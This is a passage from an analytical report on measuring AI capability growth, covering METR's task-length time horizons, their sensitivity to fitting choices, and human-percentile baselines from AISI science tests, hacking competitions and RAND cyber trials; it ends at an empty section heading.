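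This approach has a drawback for AI models that it doesn't have for school cohorts, because companies decide how many models to release. Lewis imagines a laboratory that holds back a very strong model. Releasing that model immediately would move the top of the ranking up by one place, but releasing a hundred small upgrades first would move it up by a hundred places and make progress look extremely fast.

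The order of models on the scale still lets us compare particular models, though not growth rates. Bogaart and colleagues report that, with the Bayesian fit, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Bending or stretching the finished scale would not change either probability.

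## Measuring AI by how long a task takes a person

Separately fitted indices have no common unit. Time horizons do, because they are based on how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A minute of human work is the same unit on a coding test and on a web-browsing test, but most disputes about the scale are about whether it represents the same difficulty on both.

### The method

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR developed the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, as they worked through the tasks. One short task, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes 3 seconds. One long task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30, takes 8 hours.

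A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.3 hours because the slowest person pulls it up. The geometric mean suits these data because people's times on one task tend to differ by factors, with one person taking twice as long as another. The researchers collected more than 800 attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. They had no human times for 21 of the 169 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves.

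Each AI agent then attempts every task several times. The original study used eight attempts, and METR now uses six, according to its page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is based on human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

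Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and σ is the logistic curve from Section 2. The fitted values of h and β are the ones that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

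Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.87, and logarithms are natural. Its 80% horizon is 60 × (1/4)^(1/0.87), or about 12 minutes. For an 8-hour task, log h − log t is −2.08. Multiplying by β gives −1.81, so the predicted success rate is σ(−1.81), or 14%.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
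| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.83, or e^0.6. METR's July 2025 post *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives this slope as 0.6 per doubling.

The horizon shortens steeply as the required success rate rises. By the same formula, this model reaches a 95% success rate only on tasks of about 2 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 18 seconds. METR does not publish horizons at such rates because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

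The time people take on each task sets its difficulty in advance, so the scale can't be stretched or shifted as Epoch's index can. Each model's time horizon depends only on its own results, so adding a new model doesn't change the old values.

A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably complete some and reliably fail others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

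The horizons grew roughly exponentially, from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 model in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that they doubled every 207 days on average over those years. The 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. Section 5 covers the recent pace in coding and cyber.

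### Whose time sets the scale

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software, and the people who maintained that software solved them 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors did. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. Writing simple comments in ten files took maintainers less than 5 minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half, and the agents failed at it. METR therefore describes a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge could do in 2 hours.

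The choice of people to time affects growth rates less than levels. If another group took five times as long on every task, every horizon would be five times longer, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change if the ratio between the two groups' times depended on the length of the task.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to public software, shows the effect. Its task lengths come from annotators, who estimated how long an engineer with a few hours' knowledge of the code would need. Kwa and colleagues converted the annotators' easiest category, "under 15 minutes", to 3.9 minutes, but contractors who tried four of these tasks took 33 minutes on average. For tasks in the category of 1 to 4 hours, the two figures nearly agreed, at 120 and 132 minutes. The annotators' scale therefore puts short and long tasks further apart than the contractors' times do, which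 makes early models look weaker and growth look faster.

| Model (both 2024) | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Doublings between them | 2.6 | 5.9 |

The gap between the same two models, measured in doublings of task length, is more than twice as large on one scale as on the other, even though both scales use tasks that test software skills. A comparison between fields, where different people supply the times, could be off by at least as much.

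Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the contractors. They expected a time horizon of around 8 hours, because they paid for up to 8 hours per task, but measured about 1.5 hours. They consider this too low, since their payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that people also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so perhaps no AI system will ever reach 50% success at every task length.

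### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how its results change under other reasonable assumptions. The question had become pressing because the best models were nearing the limit of what the test could measure. The test had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes.

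In one experiment, METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and left all other results unchanged. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better.

The fall comes from the shape of the logistic curve. For a strong model, the curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. A failure with a predicted chance of one in a thousand counts heavily against the fit, so the best-fitting curve is flatter, which gives such failures a higher probability. The flatter curve also falls more slowly among long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it, and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve can be steeper and reach 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over 2 hours.

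In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis offers a reason why one curve fits badly. The shortest tasks consist of a single step, while longer ones require many steps in sequence, so small differences in reliability compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps in a row 61% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time does so 36% of the time. Long tasks should therefore separate models more sharply than short ones, but the formula gives each model the same slope for short and long tasks.

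When models' 50% horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, the horizons can rank the models in the wrong order, because better results can produce a lower horizon. METR found a substantial drop of this kind only for Opus 4.6.

METR also tried other curves, including one that never predicts more than 99.5% success and several methods that assume no particular formula. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR tested the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models gave the best predictions.

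The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% point. The philosopher Toby Ord has observed that if a long task is a chain of steps with a constant risk of failure, the chance of success should fall exponentially with length. A model with a 60-minute horizon would have a 0.4% chance (one half to the eighth power) of completing an 8-hour task under the exponential curve, compared with 14% under the logistic curve.

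Human times are a further source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest task times in such data are probably overestimates, because the highest of many noisy readings is usually too high. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is rough, and for frontier models in general, METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

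The remaining check concerned the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, which a model could have seen in training. Removing them changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, or almost 5 hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning research tasks account for almost all of that drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply strong at this kind of work.

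| Treatment of the data | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The lowest value is a little more than one doubling below the highest, or seven to eight months of progress at 196 days per doubling. METR notes that reasonable choices generally give results within its published confidence intervals, which often span a factor of 2 in both directions. Those intervals reflect the choice of tasks, which METR regards as the largest source of uncertainty.

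A doubling time can be more reliable than any single horizon. An easy set of tasks lengthens the horizons of all models together, so Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the trend than in the individual values. But errors that affect only the newest models still distort the trend. Noise in the task lengths did not substantially change 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would lower only the latest points and reduce the recent growth rate. In March 2026, METR had already corrected a fitting mistake that inflated recent 50% horizons by more than earlier ones.

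In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called for much longer tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* questions whether the method can be extended indefinitely, because most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not self-contained. It mentions several possible successors, but many of them would not use human hours, the unit that allows comparisons between fields.

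### Nine benchmarks on one clock

The most direct test of a shared unit is the July 2025 post, in which METR calculated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks in several fields. METR chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find public scores for many models.

For most benchmarks, developers publish only an overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both the horizon h and the slope β. In those cases, METR assumed the slope from its own tasks, 0.6 per doubling, and found the horizon at which the formula predicts the model's actual score. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks that take people 10, 40 and 160 minutes. With a horizon of 80 minutes, the formula gives success rates of 86%, 65% and 35%, an average of 62%. A model that scores 62% therefore gets a horizon of 80 minutes.

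| Overall score | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 minutes |
| 62% | 80 minutes |
| 73% | 160 minutes |
| 89% | 640 minutes |
| 93% | 1,280 minutes |

The last two horizons are far longer than any task on the benchmark, and a gain of 4 or 5 points doubles the horizon. METR warns of large errors in this range. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's results were usually within 25% of the full method's.

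| Field | Horizon of the best models in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer's screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable in level | 0.6 doublings a year |

The computer-use result shows why level and growth should be considered separately. Time horizons for computer use were about 50 times shorter, a gap of between five and six doublings. At one doubling every four months, METR described computer use as roughly two years behind. Poor tools may explain part of the gap, since more than 75% of a sample of failures on one of the two benchmarks involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

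Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months, but this estimate uses a different kind of measurement. METR took the average distance that Tesla's system drove before a driver had to take over, as recorded by owners, and converted it into time. Doubling the horizon on this measure means that the system fails half as often per minute. Longer software tasks also tend to be harder, while a longer drive is mostly more of the same. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes a similar distinction between a task's repetitiveness and its intrinsic difficulty. The estimate also covers only Tesla, and METR thought that its competitor Waymo was probably far ahead.

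The human times in the other fields came from different sources. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, he used the times he had needed while practising for job interviews: 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium ones and 40 for hard ones. With these ratings, AI success rates fall much more steeply as tasks get longer than they do on METR's own tasks. The slopes would match if hard puzzles took 40 times as long as easy ones instead of 5 times, which METR considers unlikely. If they did, the same progress would amount to about 2.3 times as many doublings of task length. Checking the ratings requires timing more people, because it can't be done from the scores.

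The horizons from 2025 are now out of date. The best software horizon was then about 100 minutes and had reached 12 hours by February 2026. On its current page, METR still relies on the 2025 post for fields outside software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Researchers have since applied the scale to offensive cyber tasks (Section 5). The growth rates for computer use and self-driving describe the period up to 2025 and may not hold for current models.

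### When the scale applies

A time horizon is meaningful only if the time a task takes people strongly predicts how difficult it is for the AI model. If models do as well on long tasks as on short ones, the fitted curve is almost flat, and the point where it crosses 50% can lie almost anywhere. METR excluded a benchmark if the slope was below 0.25 per doubling for more than half of the models. A slope below 0.25 means that doubling the task length changes the odds of success by less than a factor of 1.28.

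Video understanding failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than 2 minutes, and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The odds of a correct answer fell by about half as the videos became about 40 times longer. With METR's usual slope, the same increase in length would divide the odds by about 24. If the trend continued, the model would drop below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, so that length is a poor measure of its skill.

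One possible explanation was that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. METR tested this by running the small model GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark of 3,000 questions that marks the segments needed for each answer. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question does not grow with the length of the video. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer, since a viewer can skip ahead.

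Job prices also did not work as a scale for measuring models. On SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance programming jobs with real payments, o1's success rate had no significant correlation with the price range. This surprised METR, because the skills involved seem close to those in other software tests. METR recommends reporting the share of the money earned, or a plain average, instead of a "task value horizon", which would measure models by the price of the jobs they can complete.

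Human time can also become a worse predictor of results on a benchmark as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a version of the science test GPQA, it appeared to predict the results of the older GPT-4 Turbo well but those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro only weakly. When scores near their maximum, the remaining errors may have little to do with how long the questions take people. A growth rate that includes these late scores partly reflects the weaker link between human time and model results.

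On METR's own tasks, the condition holds reasonably well, but length is not the only thing that affects success. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks of a minute or longer on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or the need to react in real time. For tasks of equal length, each additional point lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Progress over time was similar on messier and cleaner tasks, which is some evidence that messiness affects how well AI performs at a given time more than how fast it improves. However, the messiest tasks scored only 8 out of 16, and the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

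### Does exponential time mean exponential ability?

Lewis objects that time may exaggerate growth even when the condition holds. He suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady progress in ability produces exponential growth in time horizons. Research on human test-takers gives this idea some support. Their completion times are roughly lognormal (the logarithms follow a bell curve), and differences in ability multiply the time taken. The gap between METR's maintainers and contractors fits this pattern.

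Time horizons could grow exponentially if complex work is built in layers. For example, if each task consists of three tasks from the level below, the time a person needs triples with each level, and the horizon of an agent that climbs one level a year triples every year.

Lewis's strongest example compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, with Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If ability were proportional to time, the gain of 426 minutes would exceed all the progress AI had made up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the gain is about 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, which is much closer to what people who use the models would say. Lewis concedes that uncertainty is large at this end of the scale and that the gain was smaller on the 80% horizon, but he finds similar oddities elsewhere in the series.

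He also points out that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a model solves, at about 6 percentage points per doubling. The same scores can therefore show either exponential or linear progress, depending on whether the analyst plots the horizon or its logarithm.

The best reply is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so an agent that can complete tasks twice as long can take over larger pieces of work, whatever this implies about its intelligence. Lewis accepts that this helps a little but thinks horizons are only loosely linked to usefulness. As horizons rose from about 1 hour to about 5 hours in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of programmers went from finding a 20% slowdown with AI to finding a speed-up of up to 20%, with many caveats. Later, agents that write code changed the way many programmers work, but the horizon curve stayed on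 its earlier trend. METR says that an 8-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because most work involves other people and isn't scored automatically.

Task length is the right measure of how much work an agent can complete between two checks by a person, and its doubling time fairly summarizes growth. The case for using it is weaker for comparing how fast two skills are growing.

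Suppose each step of difficulty multiplies the time a task takes a person by a factor b. If a model gains g steps of ability a year, its time horizon doubles g × log₂ b times a year. One step a year therefore produces one doubling in a field where each step doubles human time, and two in a field where each step quadruples it. An analyst would conclude that ability was growing twice as fast in the second field, although it had risen by the same number of steps in both. Taking logarithms of the horizons does not help, because the slope still depends on b. To estimate b for each field, researchers would need a measure of difficulty that does not come from human time.

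## Measuring AI against the range of human performance

Time horizons use people to measure how long tasks are. Researchers can also compare a model's results with people's directly.

A model's human percentile is the share of a stated group that it outperforms. A model that beats 90 of 100 programmers is at the 90th percentile of that group. A human tier is a group defined by its training or record, such as PhD chemists. A parity date is when a model first matches the performance of a stated group, usually its average score.

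Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose this method for ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and attention. For each faculty, they would calculate the share of a human sample that an AI system outperforms, to build a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses.

Ranking AI against people is appealing because a rank needs no unit. "Better than 90% of professionals" has the same form for chemistry, hacking and forecasting. In forecasting, the top tier consists of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Tiers can also be combined with other scales, as in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which places them on Epoch's index much as the four-ability extension in Section 2 does.

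### Percentiles and the width of the human range

Percentiles stop at 100. Once a model beats everyone in the sample, every later model gets the same result, however much better it is.

Outperforming everyone in a sample is also limited evidence that a model outperforms everyone in the population. If a model beats all n people in a random sample, up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of the population could still beat it, at 95% confidence. This upper bound is 3% for a sample of 100 people, 12% for 24 people and 78% for two. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify, and that even a model at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

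The same gain in percentile can require very different gains in skill. If skill follows a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes a gain of 0.25 standard deviations, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes 1.10.

The human range is also wider in some skills than in others. As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst knows the true unit of ability in map reading and in code breaking. People average 100 in each skill, with a standard deviation of 10 in map reading and 30 in code breaking. An AI system starts at 70 and gains 10 a year in both skills.

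| Year | AI's ability in both skills | Percentile in map reading | Percentile in code breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 1 | 80 | 2 | 25 |
| 2 | 90 | 16 | 37 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 110 | 84 | 63 |
| 5 | 120 | 98 | 75 |
| 6 | 130 | 99.9 | 84 |

The system improves equally fast in map reading and code breaking throughout. Between years 2 and 4, however, it gains 68 percentile points in map reading and 26 in code breaking. Between years 5 and 6, it gains 2 points in map reading and 9 in code breaking. An analyst with only the percentiles would conclude that map reading was improving faster in the first period and code breaking in the second.

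AI takes two years to climb from the 16th to the 84th percentile of human performance in map reading and six years in code breaking, because the human range is three times as wide in code breaking. The time to cross the range equals its width divided by the AI's growth rate. A fast crossing can therefore mean that the AI improved quickly or that people differ little.

### What makes a human baseline sound

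A percentile or parity date is only as reliable as the human results behind it, which depend first on who is sampled. Burnell and colleagues recommend a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This suits tests of memory or attention, but most adults would score close to zero on a hacking test, so even a mediocre model would be near the 100th percentile. Tests of specialist skills need a sample of specialists, and reports often fail to describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, criticises companies for claiming scores "above human average" without defining the expertise of the people tested. Under this standard, a company must include the human baseline in its own report, even if the benchmark's original paper already contains one.

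How participants are paid affects how hard they try. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe a scheme that paid a base rate per answer plus a bonus for each correct one. Some people who found a question too hard typed a short wrong answer and moved on. For large experiments, the researchers now ask colleagues to look for ways to earn the money without doing the work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark, instead paid $200 for each finished task. Its participants had a PhD or equivalent industry experience and could spend up to five hours on each task. A flat fee like this gives no extra reward for a better answer.

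What the baseline represents depends on the time and tools allowed. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen suggest that experts with ample time and web access approximate the upper limit of human ability, while novices under time pressure resemble the average user.

Familiarity with the context also affects human performance, as METR found when it timed contractors and maintainers on the same repairs. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, reduced this gap in familiarity by recruiting 24 people with directly relevant research experience. Before seeing their task, they spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying its field and writing a short literature review.

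Analysts must also decide whether to compare a model with a typical individual, the best individual or a team. In *TasteVal*, at least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt sets the baseline. The better of two randomly chosen experts is, on average, at the 67th percentile of experts, and the best of four is at the 80th, so a model that matches the baseline outperforms the average expert. Different experts may also set the baseline on different tasks, so the combined baseline can be higher than any one expert's overall score.

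A newer difficulty is that people now use AI themselves. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Anthropic's coding assistant with Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agent under test. The agent trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks. That result reflects what a person adds to the model, so it can't be used to date when the model matched unaided people. *ABC-Bench* prohibited AI assistance and checked for it by reviewing screenshots and comparing submissions with AI-generated answers.

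People and models also need to do the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. *CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioural experiments for AI agents, takes most of its human baselines from earlier studies. Its visual recognition images are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so the listed baseline probably understates how well people would do and makes the agents look better than they should. The researchers also turned off the deadlines for agents, so no agent could run out of time. They plan to collect new human results on their own platform for all ten tasks.

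*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) ran autonomous agents on the challenges of a live university contest while humans were competing, so it did not have to take its human baseline from another source.

### Biology and chemistry

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the clearest dates for when AI matched human experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge of the field. The human baseline comes from PhD holders and professionals with equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy.

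AISI also tested how well models solve problems that arise during experiments, first from text and later from images.

| Test | Experts' average score | First model above the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | First quarter of 2024 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting, text | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting, images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 |

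AISI plots model scores relative to the experts' average. In biology, models went from 40% below this average in 2022 to 60% above it in 2025, or from about 23% of the marks to about 61%. The scale still separates models after they pass the experts, but its maximum differs between tests. A perfect score would be 2.6 times the experts' average in biology and 2.1 times in chemistry, so equal growth on this scale does not mean equal progress towards a perfect score.

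The parity dates depend on accurate baselines. If a baseline is too low, the parity date is too early by the size of the error divided by the yearly gain. In biology, the yearly gain was about a third of the experts' average score. If better-prepared experts would have scored 44% instead of 38%, the biology parity date would be about half a year later, a shift as large as the gap between the biology and chemistry dates.

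An error of that size is plausible. People who work in biosecurity policy may know little about laboratory technique, which would lower the average. PhD holders can also do badly outside their own specialty, as the GPQA results in Section 2 show. The time allowed for these sets is unclear. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* describes an earlier round of over 600 questions in which experts had web search and up to an hour. Experts given a full day might do better.

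Grading is another possible source of error, because AISI uses a language model to mark the answers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen check whether the model's marks agree with those of human experts, typically on 50 answers from each new system, and whether it is biased against human responses. They found no sign that such graders favor their own output.

AISI also sorts its cyber tasks into four tiers, from technical non-expert to expert, but it defines these tiers by the experience a person would need for each task, which is at least 10 years for expert tasks. The best models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks by late 2025, and a model completed an expert-level task for the first time that year. Completing one such task does not show parity with experts, because that would require knowing how often experts succeed.

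### Hacking competitions

Capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs) provide readily available data on human hacking performance. In these competitions, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden strings of text called flags. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports on two CTFs that the research group Palisade Research opened to AI teams in March 2025.

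In the first event, the organizers chose 20 challenges that agents could solve without contacting other machines, and aimed to make them hard enough that AI would solve about half. The best AI team solved 19 and came 20th. The second event was a public competition with 62 challenges, in which the best AI agent solved 20 and came 859th.

| Event | Registered teams | Teams that solved at least one challenge | Best AI rank | Share of registered teams | Share of teams that solved at least one |
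|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 403 | 158 | 20th | Top 5% | Top 13% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 3,994 | 859th | Top 10% | Top 21% |

Many people register for an open competition and never seriously take part, so a percentile among registered teams is a poor measure of skill. If only the teams that solved at least one problem are counted, the AI's percentile distance from the top more than doubles, although its results are the same.

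Tools had a larger effect. One of Palisade's agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, came 21st in the first event and 2,496th in the second, less than two weeks later. About two-thirds of the challenges in the second event required contact with external machines, which Palisade had not designed its setup for.

Ranks also depend on when they are recorded. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by the team that finished 20th, reports that the team ranked 6th overall during the first three hours, after which it paused its agent. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so only speed determined their order.

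The strength of the competitors matters just as much. Anthropic reported that its model Claude came 30th of 161 teams in one 2025 contest but solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, a more demanding one.

A later event, NeuroGrid, compared AI and human teams at several levels of skill. In November 2025, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight attempted the same 36 challenges over 72 hours. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate across the whole field, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Only about 46% of the human-only teams solved any, and because human hacking skill varies this widely, an AI system can pass the median team long before it passes the best one.

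Newer results are closer to the top of the range. The security company Tenzai claimed in March 2026 that its autonomous system had ranked in the top 1% across several CTFs, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026). Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that Tenzai took first place that summer, the highest rank any later system could reach, in a three-month contest to find weaknesses in the live networks of companies and government agencies. It used models from the Chinese start-up Z.ai.

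Human performance is also changing. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at a large 2026 competition used AI agents. The median solve came 26 hours into the event in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026, and the number of teams that solved everything rose from 2 to 15. The event's challenges and entrants also changed, so it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. But a model that stays at the same percentile among such teams may have improved a great deal, because the teams have improved too. A fixed human baseline from before AI assistance avoids this problem, if the tasks stay secret.

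### The RAND trial and its follow-up

A controlled trial by RAND, a research organisation, shows what happens when most people score zero. AISI commissioned the trial to learn how much AI helps people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 157 participants hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

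Three of the challenges were attack chains, which required a complete attack from start to finish. On the easiest, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical skills. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, and the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. Refusals may have reduced the benefit, since models declined to answer half of the people with AI access at least once.

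RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, using Claude Code with two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person intervened only when processes stopped responding.

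By April 2026, agents had passed both the novices and the technical participants on these tasks. The size of their lead is unknown. Almost all the human scores on the harder chains were zero, so any agent that completed them would be near the 100th percentile, however long it took. The sample also included no expert hackers, who could have extended the range upwards.

The two studies don't give a growth rate either. In the first, people had chatbots from 2025, and in the second, newer models attempted the tasks as agents. The improvement could come from better models, from letting the AI act by itself, or from both. In at least one case, an agent also built on progress that a different model had left in the target system.

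Sperisen and colleagues conclude that CTFs may be near saturation, and that tests now need defenders who respond to attacks. AISI has since built a harder simulated network, without planted weaknesses but also without human defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours for the newer model and 42.6 hours for the older one. If people had failed on the same network, both models would be at the 100th percentile of human performance, although the newer one was almost three times as fast.

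### Which comparisons survive rescaling

As Section 1 noted, percentiles are only one order-preserving way to label results. An analyst could also describe a system by the number of standard deviations between it and the average person, or by how rare its skill is among people. In the example of map reading and code breaking, the system's progress from year 5 to year 6 looks like this:

| Label | Map reading | Code breaking | Faster |
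|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 98 to 99.9 (gain of 2 points) | 75 to 84 (gain of 9 points) | Code breaking |
| Standard deviations above average | 2 to 3 (gain of 1) | 0.67 to 1 (gain of 0.33) | Map reading |
| Rarity among people | 1 in 44 to 1 in 741 | 1 in 4 to 1 in 6 | Map reading |

A comparison of percentile points gained per year therefore fails the test from Section 1, since an equally reasonable labelling reverses it.

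The order in which a system passes matched tiers does not have this problem, provided the tiers are comparable. In the example, the system reaches the top 16% of map readers in year 4 and the top 16% of code breakers in year 6, whichever label the analyst uses. AISI's biology and chemistry baselines come close to being comparable because one institute sampled people with similar qualifications in both fields. "PhD biologist" and "registered entrant in a hacking competition" are not matched tiers, so comparing the dates when AI matched each group would reflect differences between the groups more than differences in AI capabilities.

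Comparing skills at more than one tier is also useful. The same system was already at the 16th percentile of code breakers in year 0, but reached that level in map reading only in year 2. It reached the high tier in map reading first, however, so neither skill is ahead at both tiers. The claim that one skill has overtaken another relative to people is strongest if that skill passes every matched tier first.

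Even then, passing a tier first does not show faster growth, because the system may have started closer to it. The time between two tiers also stays the same if the scale is relabelled, but it depends on how far apart people at those tiers are as well as on how fast the AI improves. To separate these two effects, researchers would need to measure the distance between the tiers in a unit that both skills share.

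## Measured growth in coding and offensive cyber skill

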